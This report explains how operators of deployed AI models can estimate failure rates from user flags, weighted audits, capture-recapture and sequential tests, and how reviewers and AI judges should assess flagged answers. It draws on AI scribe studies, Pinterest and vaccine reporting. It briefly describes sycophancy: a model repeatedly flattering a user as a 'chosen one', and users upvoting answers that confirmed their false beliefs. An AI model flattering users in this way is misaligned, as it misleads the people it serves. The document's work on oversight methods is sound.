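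The weights are essential here. The 1,000 reviews would contain about 69 failures, and an operator who forgot the weights would report a failure rate of 6.9% for the whole assistant, when the true rate is 5.2%. (The same weights are useful later if the developer trains on the reviewed answers.)

Pinterest runs a weighted audit of this kind every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The item's chance of selection is then proportional to

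number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant ensures that an item with a very low score can still enter the sample. After labelling the sample, the system divides each item's views by its chance of selection. It then divides the total for the items that break the rule by the total for all sampled items. The risk score therefore affects which items Pinterest examines but not whether they count as violations. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate should become less precise but not biased.

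Dobi and colleagues report that across Pinterest's policies, the share of views that go to violating content correlates only weakly with user reports that reviewers confirmed. This is direct evidence that even accurate reports can be a poor guide to how much goes wrong, although Pinterest's users are looking at images, not asking a chatbot for advice. Pinterest also uses a single daily sample to compare countries, parts of the app, and older and newer content. An assistant's operator could do the same by storing the language, topic and model version with each sampled answer, though small groups may have too few sampled answers for a useful estimate.

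Concentrating the audit on risky answers can make the estimate worse. In the invented week used earlier to compare review rules, the assistant gave 10,000 answers, and the 1,000 with the lowest model confidence contained 150 of the 400 failures. A random sample of 200 answers would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 270 failures either way. If the operator instead took 100 answers from the low-confidence group and 100 from the rest, the sample would contain about 18 failures instead of eight, but the margin would grow to about 300. This is because most failures are among the other 9,000 answers, where each sampled answer now represents 90 answers instead of 50. Taking 40 from the low-confidence group and 160 from the rest gives the smallest margin, about 250.

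So an operator should oversample risky answers heavily to repair as many answers as possible, but only slightly to estimate the failure rate. Pinterest's staff manage this trade-off for a new policy by increasing the influence of the risk score only until the sample contains enough violations, and they track how much the uneven weights reduce precision.

An AI judge can also help decide where human reviews are most useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a design in which a language model rates a large sample and people review part of it, with fewer human reviews for the kinds of item where the model predicts human ratings well. The saving is greatest when the model predicts ratings well for some kinds and poorly for others. If an operator finds that an AI judge rates formatting much as people do but is unreliable on tax law, it might move most of the human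 reviews to tax law.

### Rare failures and mistaken reviewers

A random audit can miss very rare failures. If 200 reviews find none, the formula gives an estimate of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or some 300 failures in 20,000 answers. Meta has the same problem when it estimates how often Facebook users see violating content, and can give only an upper limit for the rarest violations, according to its *Prevalence metric*. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that direct sampling, given the same number of labels as the paper's own method, found no failures for most of the models and failure types tested. An operator worried about one rare and dangerous kind of answer needs a targeted search as well as an audit.

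Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate, and false alarms distort it most when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless items as violations. About half of the apparent violations are then mistakes, so the estimate is nearly twice the true rate. Missing 10% of the real violations would lower the estimate by only 10%.

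Reviewer errors distort the estimated rates of common failures less than those of rare ones, but they can still make a comparison between groups misleading. In an invented example, reviewers recognise 90% of failures and wrongly mark 2% of good answers as failures. If the true failure rate is 4% in group A and 10% in group B, the measured rates will be about 5.5% and 10.8%. The assistant will then seem to fail group B about twice as often as group A, when the true ratio is 2.5.

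An operator who knows the two error rates can reverse the distortion:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures recognised − false alarm rate)

For group B this gives (0.108 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 10% again. Dobi and colleagues advise measuring the error rates on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because reviewers may find some kinds of item harder than others. Pinterest needs such checks because a language model does its daily labelling. The model is about 15 times faster than the earlier human process, at less than a tenth of the cost. Staff compare its labels with majority votes among human reviewers before they rely on it.

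Operators with only a few human labels can combine them with a large set of verdicts from an AI judge to estimate the error rates and the failure rate together, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. For audits that combine a random sample with an existing reporting system, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) extends the formula that Lyles and colleagues use so that it allows for errors in the assessments.

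### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Many organisations have reports but no audit, and an outside body may not be able to run one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an organisation can infer about groups from the reports alone. The method starts by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If people over 65 are 10% of an assistant's users but send 20% of the reports, the ratio is two.

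The group might be suffering more harm, or it might just report more readily. To separate these possibilities, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It counts false reports as well as true ones, so it equals the reporting rate only when there are no false flags. In symbols, with G for the group:

ρ(G) = P(report | G) ÷ P(harm | G)

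and ρ without the G is the same ratio for all users together. The group's *relative risk* is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, or P(harm | G) ÷ P(harm).

If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/b.

The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the definition gives P(harm | G) = P(report | G) ÷ ρ(G), and likewise P(harm) = P(report) ÷ ρ. Dividing one by the other gives

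relative risk = [P(report | G) ÷ P(report)] ÷ [ρ(G) ÷ ρ]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals P(G | report) ÷ P(G), the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. This ratio is at least β, and the second bracket is at most b, so the relative risk is at least β/b.

In the paper's example, no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average, and one group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users. That group's relative risk is therefore at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

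The operator cannot calculate b from the reports and has to assume it or measure it separately. A wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion. In the invented case, group A has 80% of the answers and 94% of the flags, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.18 if each answer is treated as a user. If the operator assumes that everyone reports equally readily, b is 1 and group A appears to have at least 18% more failures than average. But group A's report-to-incidence ratio is actually 1.53 times the average. Dividing 1.18 by 1.53 gives 0.77, which matches the invented case, where group A has 23% fewer failures than average.

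Group B has 20% of the answers but 6% of the flags, so its flag rate is 0.29 times the average. Its true relative risk is nonetheless 1.9, because its ratio of flags to failures is only 0.15 times the average. The bound works in only one direction. A high share of flags can be evidence of harm if the group does not report failures much more readily than others, but a low share is evidence of safety only if the operator also knows that the group does not report much less readily. There is good reason to doubt this for users who read poorly, fear the reviewer or trust the assistant completely.

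### Raising an alarm while reports are still arriving

An operator who checks the shares every day will eventually see some group over-represented by chance. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check, so repeating it daily produces too many false alarms. Dai and colleagues use *sequential tests*, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

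One of their tests works like a bet against the claim that a group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of users. For example, if a group has 10% of the users and β is 2, the claim is that the group sends at most 20% of the reports. The test starts with a stake of 1. With a moderate bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the group sends more, the stake tends to grow, and the test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in to speed up that growth.

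When the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. An operator who watches 29 groups and wants no more than a 10% chance of any false alarm has to wait until a group's stake reaches 290. Because stakes grow by multiplication, testing many groups takes only moderately longer than testing one.

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They replayed the reports in the order a national database received them in 2021, and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 5 April. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were the most affected.

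This case was easy in some respects, because the researchers already knew which side effect to examine and the over-representation was large. They also assumed that no group sent false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports, which they could not confirm from the database.

Their second, harder test used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders, and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No applicants had sent reports, so the researchers simulated complaints from some or all of those who were rejected. In one version, rejected applicants with healthy finances complained most often. In another, every rejected applicant complained. In a third, those with the worst finances complained most often, so many reports did not correspond to the harm as defined.

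With β at 1.2, the betting test needed between about 400 and 640 reports on average to flag one of 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70. With β at 1.8, it needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. Reporting habits had little effect on which groups this test flagged, but a quicker test was less robust to them. At one setting, when the applicants with the worst finances complained most, the groups the quicker test flagged first had hardly any extra harm, with an average relative risk of 1.05.

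These tests could suit an operator with thousands of flags, but not one that gets only ten a month from the group that matters. They also treat reports as independent, which is wrong when a few people send many of them. For example, one physician wrote a third of the comments about one hospital's AI scribe. Counting each user at most once for each kind of problem would help. An operator could compare languages, topics or versions of the model as well as demographic groups.

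The method works best alongside an occasional random audit. In the invented case, the audit estimates how many failures each group had, which gives each group's report-to-incidence ratio. If reporting habits change slowly, the operator can use those ratios to choose b and then watch the daily flags for sudden changes until the next audit. A redesigned flag button or a friendlier tone may change those habits, in which case the operator would have to measure them again.

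### Learning from repeated reports of the same fault

Cities face a similar difficulty with fallen trees and potholes, because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) describes a way to distinguish the two without inspecting every street. When several residents report the same fallen tree, the first report establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of later reports shows how readily people there report such problems.

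For incidents of one type, the estimate is

reporting speed = further reports ÷ total days of observation after the first report

The count excludes the first report of each incident, because an incident enters the data only when someone reports it. Observation ends when the city inspects the problem or after a fixed maximum time. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by that rate. The end point may depend on the reports received so far, but it must not determine the count in advance. For example, if observation always stopped just before the second report, every incident would have zero further reports.

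Liu and colleagues applied this method to more than 220,000 requests about street trees in New York. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average wait for a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. After accounting for the type and severity of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster.

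The researchers checked these estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the storm damage had occurred. The city received more than 15,000 requests in a day after the storm, instead of the usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing types of incident or neighbourhoods than at estimating the delay for a particular incident.

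The method requires different people to come across the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private incidents, such as bedbugs in a flat. Most of an assistant's answers are also private, because only one user sees each of them.

But some failures have a common cause that affects many users, such as an outdated rule in the assistant's documents or an index that leaves out pathology reports. An operator who groups flags by cause can treat each fault like a fallen tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have flagged ten such faults in advice about benefits. The operator observes the faults after their first flags, for a total of 200 days across all ten, and receives ten more flags from other users. The reporting speed is 10/200, or 0.05 a day, so a fault of this type lasts 20 days on average before anyone flags it. The chance that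 a fault lasting 30 days receives no flag is e^(−0.05 × 30), or about 22%.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for an assistant. It includes only faults that someone has flagged, which are more likely to be the ones users notice easily, and it omits any fault that nobody can notice. Users may also discuss a fault online and then flag it together, as Cursor's customers might have done with the invented login policy, and the operator would mistake this for fast reporting. Repeated flags can still show that users report one kind of shared fault much faster than another, which a simple count of flags cannot.

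### Using the overlap between two channels

If an automated checker also looks for failures, the operator can compare its findings with the users' flags to estimate how many failures both missed. This method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in the next catch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers confirm 120 failures from flags and 80 from the checker, and that four failures appear in both lists. Users flagged four of the checker's 80, or 5%. If they flagged the same share of all failures, then 120 is 5% of the total, and the total is 2,400. In general,

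total = (failures in list 1 × failures in list 2) ÷ failures in both

The two lists contain 196 different failures, so the estimate implies that about 2,200 others are in neither.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used this formula and names four conditions for it. The lists must be independent, so that being in one does not affect a case's chance of being in the other. Researchers must be able to match cases across the lists. Every case must have the same chance of entering a given list, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. An operator can easily meet the last condition by using one month's answers, and can easily match cases if both channels record the same answer ID. By contrast, *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, which describes a count in Cambodia, warns that researchers may not have recognised some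 children who appeared twice, which would make the estimate too high.

Only four failures appear in both lists, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. Three matches would have given 3,200, and five would have given 1,920. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula that adjusts for small counts, which here gives about 1,960. The usual 95% range for that figure is roughly 500 to 3,400, and even this assumes that the lists are independent.

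Users and an automated checker are unlikely to be independent, because both catch some failures easily and almost never catch others. Suppose there are 2,400 failures that either channel could catch and another 3,600 that neither can, such as fluent answers with a plausible but false detail. The operator still sees 120 failures flagged by users, 80 caught by the checker and four caught by both, and estimates 2,400, although the true total is 6,000. The data would be the same if there were no hidden failures or 50,000 of them.

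Milder versions of the problem also lower the estimate. When users and the checker both tend to catch obvious failures, their lists overlap more than chance would predict, and a larger overlap produces a lower estimate of the failures that remain. If the two channels tend to catch different kinds of failure, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can check for dependence between them. For an assistant, the third source might be complaints to customer service. This would help with some kinds of dependence but would not reveal failures that all three sources miss.

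*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that the method may give little warning when it is wrong. The study used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. Under favourable conditions, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But when Theodoro simulated logs that lost an additional fifth of the actions that one of them already could not record, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time. The range was hardly any wider than before, so a reader would have had no reason to distrust the result.

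An estimate from two channels is therefore best treated as a rough minimum when users and the checker probably share blind spots. In the example, an operator who had found 196 failures could still conclude from it that there were probably many more. A random sample avoids the dependence problem because chance alone decides which answers are in it. The overlap formula is of little use with a small sample, since a random 1% of all group B's answers would contain, on average, only 0.1 flagged failures. But the operator knows the sampling probability and so doesn't need to infer it from the overlap. Reviewing a random sample of 200 unflagged answers takes less than seven hours and gives a range for group B's failures, including those nobody noticed, provided that the reviewers can recognise them.

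## Deciding whether a flagged answer was wrong

Reviewers often disagree about what counts as a failure, and the number of failures they find can vary severalfold depending on their instructions. The most detailed evidence comes from AI scribes, which draft notes of medical visits.

### What the reviewer needs to see

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest-pain consultation in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. The mistake could have kept a heart attack patient from getting aspirin. If a doctor flagged such a note, a reviewer who saw only the note would have no reason to object to it. The reviewer would need the transcript, and preferably the recording too, to catch the mistake.

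Reviewers also need the whole answer. In the same study, AI reviewers dismissed many alleged omissions, and an AI audit of 40 dismissals found ten in which the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When a doctor rechecked ten dismissals, the doctor saw only part of the note for eight and declined to judge two. For a chatbot, the reviewer needs the conversation up to the flagged answer, which Sharma and colleagues used in their study of Claude ratings, and any later messages that explain the problem.

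The information the assistant had also matters. If a patient says the pain began "yesterday", an AI scribe that was given the date of the visit can properly write down a calendar date, but one without it is guessing.

A specific comment from the user can help. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash correct planted errors, it fixed 85% when a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong and 91% when the user pointed to the problem. Human reviewers may benefit too, which is a good reason to ask users for a short comment after a thumbs-down.

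### How the review standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations without real patients through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 5,898 possible errors that it rated important enough to review. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

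The test conditions account for part of this rate. The scribes had no patient records, and some invented a name or sex that a clinic's system might have supplied. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

The review instruction had a much larger effect. The researchers compared one model's verdicts on 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model had to refute a proposed error if refuting it was at all defensible, excuse paraphrase, justified inference and clinically immaterial differences, and reject anything uncertain. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.

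| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An operator could therefore make an assistant look several times better or worse by rewriting one paragraph of the reviewers' guidelines. The reviewers in this experiment were AI models, and nobody has measured whether people would respond as strongly to the same change.

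Neither instruction matches this report's definition of a failure. The lenient one includes trivial faults, and the strict one excludes serious errors when the model is unsure. A written standard has to settle such borderline cases in advance. For example, it should state whether text under the wrong heading counts as a failure, since the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about this and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. It should also cover how much the assistant may infer and what a reviewer should do when the evidence is unclear.

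*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the census, offers a useful test for scribes, which is whether the note would give a clinician a different understanding of the patient than the conversation justifies. For an assistant that advises on benefits, the test might be whether the answer would lead someone to miss a payment or a deadline. If the operator later changes the standard, reviewers should rejudge some old answers under the new one so that the effect of the new standard isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

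Reviewers also need questions they can answer consistently. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, studied doctors' complaints about an AI scribe made by Suki, the researchers' employer. Doctors often complained that content was in the wrong section. The researchers split this complaint into narrower questions, such as whether the patient's history contained a treatment plan, and tested both the broad and narrow versions on notes with planted errors.

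Given the broad complaint, an AI judge found all 126 planted errors but also objected to 28 of 40 notes without planted errors. Given narrower questions, it found 109 of the 126 errors and objected to between 2% and 26% of those 40 notes, depending on the question. Much of the drop in false alarms came from more detailed instructions. With equally detailed instructions, the narrower questions still produced fewer false alarms per question, but the broad complaint was better for deciding whether a note had any such error. An operator could use the broad complaint to select notes for review and the narrower questions to reach a verdict.

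### Blind checks and disagreement between reviewers

Two clinicians checked small samples from the scribe census without knowing which errors the AI panel had upheld. One, a study author, accepted 20 of 21 upheld errors as genuine. The other, who had no part in the study, accepted 12 of 12. With samples this small, the true share of upheld errors that are genuine could be as low as about three-quarters.

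The samples also included 13 errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too. Together they rejected only one of 46 items. This is partly because the panel, following a strict instruction, had rejected errors that an ordinary reader would want corrected. But every item was an alleged error, with no deliberate decoys, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check.

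Reviewers may fall into the same habit if their queue contains only flagged answers. The operator can mix in the unflagged answers from the random audit without telling reviewers which are which. This adds no review time, because someone has to read those answers anyway. The operator should also add a few answers that experts have already confirmed as correct, to measure how often reviewers see errors that aren't there. Unflagged or highly rated answers can't be used for this unless they are checked first. According to Gupta and colleagues' AI judges, even notes that doctors rated five out of five left out about 21% of the relevant facts.

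Hiding the flag also hides the user's comment, which may contain the decisive fact. The reviewer could give a provisional verdict, then read the comment and give a final one. If the operator keeps both verdicts, it can check whether reviewers change their minds because of new facts or merely because somebody complained. None of these studies tested this procedure.

The reviewer has to know the subject, and sometimes has to be a specialist in one part of it. Gupta and colleagues set aside complaints about billing codes because they couldn't be judged from the note and transcript without billing expertise. Reviewers also need time and a reason to do the work, as the ASHABot trial showed when nurse-midwives ignored most requests.

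Even qualified reviewers disagree. Two clinicians independently marked errors in ten of Gupta and colleagues' notes. They agreed on which notes contained errors but often disagreed on which sentences did. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for unsupported statements and 0.61 for omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians judged alleged errors in notes, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar measure.

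Kappa is worth calculating because the raw percentage can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. In the census, the two AI reviewers agreed on 86.2% of proposed errors. But one rejected 90.6% of them and the other 81.3%, so they would often have agreed by chance:

chance agreement = (0.906 × 0.813) + (0.094 × 0.187) = 0.754

kappa = (0.862 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) = 0.44

An operator can measure how consistently reviewers judge answers by giving a random sample, perhaps one in ten, to two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts. A more senior reviewer can settle disagreements after reading both sets of reasons. If two reviewers keep disagreeing, there may be a gap in the standard or in the assistant's sources. The two eye doctors who disagreed about washing hair after surgery, for example, needed to settle on one rule.

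### When an AI reads the flag first

Operators with many flags will want an AI to summarise them or suggest a verdict. The closest evidence on how this affects reviewers comes from fact-checking experiments.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check AI-generated answers about science articles, 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and a third had an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. People with the explanation were fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for those with the full article, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were correct.

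The reported averages imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong answers with the AI explanation, 74% with the full article and 81% with the passages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with the explanation wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that people caught fewer wrong answers with the explanation. The researchers had asked the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral summary might do less harm. Professional reviewers might also be more sceptical.

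In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of AI help at Google DeepMind. Participants checked sentences from Gemini's answers, and the main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not detectably reduce accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the verdict was right, but made participants significantly less accurate than unassisted reviewers when it was wrong. After participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together reduced their accuracy.

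For flags, it therefore seems safer to have the AI find the relevant passages but withhold its opinion until the reviewer has given a verdict. The opinion can still be useful afterwards. In Gupta and colleagues' study, clinicians first marked 44 sentences as containing unsupported statements. After a second look at every disagreement with the AI judge, the total rose to 102. The person settling the disagreements could see the AI's verdicts, so some of the increase may reflect deference to the AI. But another clinician who had not seen those verdicts also found more errors than the first reviewers, which suggests they had missed some.

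Letting an AI close flags without human review is riskier, especially when the complaint is that something is missing. Fox and colleagues report that AI judges in their companion study distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with missing content. Omissions were the most common reason for a thumbs-down in the Brussels hospital pilot, so an AI that closes flags on its own could discard many of the most important ones.

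Sorting flags by topic is easier than judging their importance. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used an AI to classify 283 of an AI reviewer's comments on research papers, all of which users had downvoted. The researchers agreed with 23 of the 26 classifications they checked. All three disagreements were about whether a correct comment was trivial or substantial, a judgment much like deciding whether an omission is serious enough to be a failure. An operator who lets an AI close flags should have people review a random sample of the closed ones.

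### Separating failures from disappointed expectations

Users sometimes flag a real problem that isn't a wrong answer. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, followed 107 pieces of feedback on Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns medical conversations into entries in a patient's record. Their employer, Canvas Medical, makes the agent. The team could fix a fault, ask the user to clarify, explain how the product worked, log a feature request, adjust the product for one organisation or investigate further.

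They report only 19 outcomes: seven explanations to users, six fixes, four requests for customisation and two feature requests. The team gave no outcome for the 26 of 107 entries that contained praise, but most of the complaints have no reported outcome either. The 19 outcomes therefore cannot show what share of complaints were justified.

One fix began with a doctor's complaint that the agent had attributed the patient's father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The agent's logs cover each step from the audio to the final entry, and the team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. After they rewrote the instructions and changed the speech recognition provider, only two more complaints of this kind arrived.

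The categories describe what the team did, not whether the output was wrong. Shah and colleagues use "customer education" when the system works as designed but the user expected something else. However, a system can work as designed and still leave out something serious, and a company reviewing its own product has an incentive to blame the user's expectations. It is therefore better to record the verdict separately from the remedy. The table lists five proposed verdicts, and only the first counts towards the failure rate.

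| Verdict | Example | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The note lists an allergy the patient never mentioned | The correction, and what to do if they have already acted on the answer |
| Correct but unwelcome | The assistant advises rest when the user wants antibiotics | The reason for the advice and its source |
| A matter of preference | An accurate note is longer than the doctor likes | How to change the setting, if there is one |
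| Fault outside the answer | The user cannot stop a paused recording | Whether someone will fix it |
| Undecided | The recording is inaudible | What information would help, or that the reviewer cannot tell |

Reviewers should count undecided cases separately because leaving them out can hide a lot of uncertainty. In a hypothetical set of 100 flags, if reviewers find 40 failures and cannot decide on 15, the share of failures is between 40% and 55%.

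The user should get a reply whatever the verdict, preferably before acting on the answer. A wait of nearly three hours, the average at the Bangalore eye hospital, is fine for a question about next week but may be too long for one about a dose due tonight. If the reviewer rejects the flag, the reply should give the reason and let the user add facts or ask for another reviewer.

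## Auditing a deployed model through its flags

Each flag concerns one answer, but flags can also be evidence about the assistant as a whole. Dai and colleagues explain how in their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, mentioned earlier, which they first published in 2025 and revised in June 2026. They know of no public system in mainstream use that works this way for AI, so most of their evidence comes from other fields.

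### Who runs the channel and who may report

A developer that runs its own channel knows when it changed the model, can look up further data and can undo a bad update. But it can also define the channel's scope too narrowly, ignore the findings or keep them to itself. A client, such as a hospital that buys an AI scribe, can't change the product directly, but it can press the vendor for a fix and tell staff when not to rely on the tool. An outside body usually knows little beyond what the reports contain and has to rely on publicity or legal action.

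Outsiders also struggle to keep their audits going. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports from people who regretted watching a YouTube video. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Foundations fund many such projects, which often stop when the money runs out.

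Most flag buttons accept reports only from the person using the assistant, but the assistant can also affect other people, such as a patient whose notes an AI scribe drafts. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, someone reports that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner is unlikely to flag this, for the same reason that Claude users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that confirmed their false beliefs. A button under a single answer also doesn't suit a problem that builds up over weeks. An operator could accept such reports through a form open to anyone, but might need the partner's consent before reading the conversations.

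Dai and colleagues give four examples of a finding that would trigger action:

| System | Who runs the channel | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | US health agencies | A side effect turns up more often than usual | Study it further and notify the public |
| A bank's loan algorithm | A non-profit | The algorithm harms one group disproportionately | Gather evidence for a discrimination case |
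| An AI scribe | A hospital | The scribe makes a clinically important type of error | Tell the vendor and give clinicians guidelines |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | A new model behaves dangerously on a wide scale | Return to the previous version and find out why tests missed the problem |

Only the vaccine system already works this way. The loan example is hypothetical, the ChatGPT one is speculative, and the hospital has so far grouped its doctors' comments only retrospectively.

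An administrator who already has a harm in mind can count the reports of it and apply a statistical test, like the tests for over-represented groups described earlier. Software can also sort reports by topic, which may reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, but a person then has to judge whether a new cluster means anything. An operator probably needs both methods. It also has to guard against organised campaigns in which many people send reports to make a product look bad. Reading a sample of the reports before acting on them would catch the cruder attempts.

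### Vaccine reports and bank complaints

Dai and colleagues support their case for grouping by comparing two American systems. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination. Because people also fall ill for unrelated reasons, officials look for combinations of a vaccine and a side effect that are reported unusually often. Doctors noticed myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination and published individual cases before researchers used VAERS reports to work out who was most at risk.

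The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, also takes reports from the public, but it forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues argue that this process settles individual cases but neglects patterns across them. They know of no further enforcement or legislation that has resulted from insights from the complaint database.

That claim looks too strong. The CFPB's *Life cycle of enforcement action* lists consumer complaints first among the sources the bureau uses to decide what to investigate. Littwin (2016), whose article Dai and colleagues cite on how the system works, writes that the bureau uses complaints to inform supervision, rulemaking and enforcement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) attributes some of the more than $20 billion that the bureau has obtained for consumers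 directly to individual complaints.

These general statements don't establish that any particular case began with a pattern across many complaints rather than one striking complaint. But the bureau has looked for patterns. In 2023 it published a report on bank chatbots that drew on customers' complaints, and it later planned new rules on the same problem. It is easier to defend the narrower criticism that the complaint system is built to get each person a response, whereas VAERS is built to detect patterns. An assistant's operator can use the same flag for both, by replying to the user and then adding the reviewer's verdict to a count.

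The bureau's figures also show why the count has to be broken down by product. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports about 6.6 million complaints in 2025. According to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, that is more than twice the 2024 total, and 88% of the complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. If complaints about every other product doubled from their 2025 level while credit and consumer reporting complaints stayed the same, the total would rise by only about 12%.

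### Setting an alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 50,000 answers a day and users flag 100 of them. Even if nothing changes, the count will vary from day to day. If flags arrive independently, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is the square root of the average:

√100 = 10 flags

If a model averages 100 flags a day, a day with 130 is three standard deviations above average. Chance alone would produce a count that high on about one day in 440, so an operator could set an alarm at 130 and expect less than one false alarm a year. If a bad update raises the average to 130, the alarm will go off on the first day about half the time, and by the second day about three times in four.

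Real flags are less regular than this. People use a work assistant less at weekends, and one annoyed user may send twenty flags in an afternoon. If the true standard deviation is 20, a count of 130 is only 1.5 standard deviations above average and will come up every few weeks. The operator should measure the variation in its own past data, compare Mondays with Mondays, and divide the number of flags by the number of answers to account for changes in usage.

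A fault that affects few answers is much harder to see. Say the assistant starts giving a wrong deadline for one benefit, which affects 50 answers a day, and users flag 5% of those. That adds 2.5 flags a day to the usual 100, a quarter of a standard deviation. The extra flags add up over time, but so does the random variation. After *d* days the fault has added 2.5*d* flags and the standard deviation of the total is 10√*d*, so the excess reaches three standard deviations when

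2.5*d* = 3 × 10√*d*

which gives *d* = 144. The operator would need almost five months, and the usual rate would have to stay perfectly steady throughout. By then users would have received 7,200 wrong answers.

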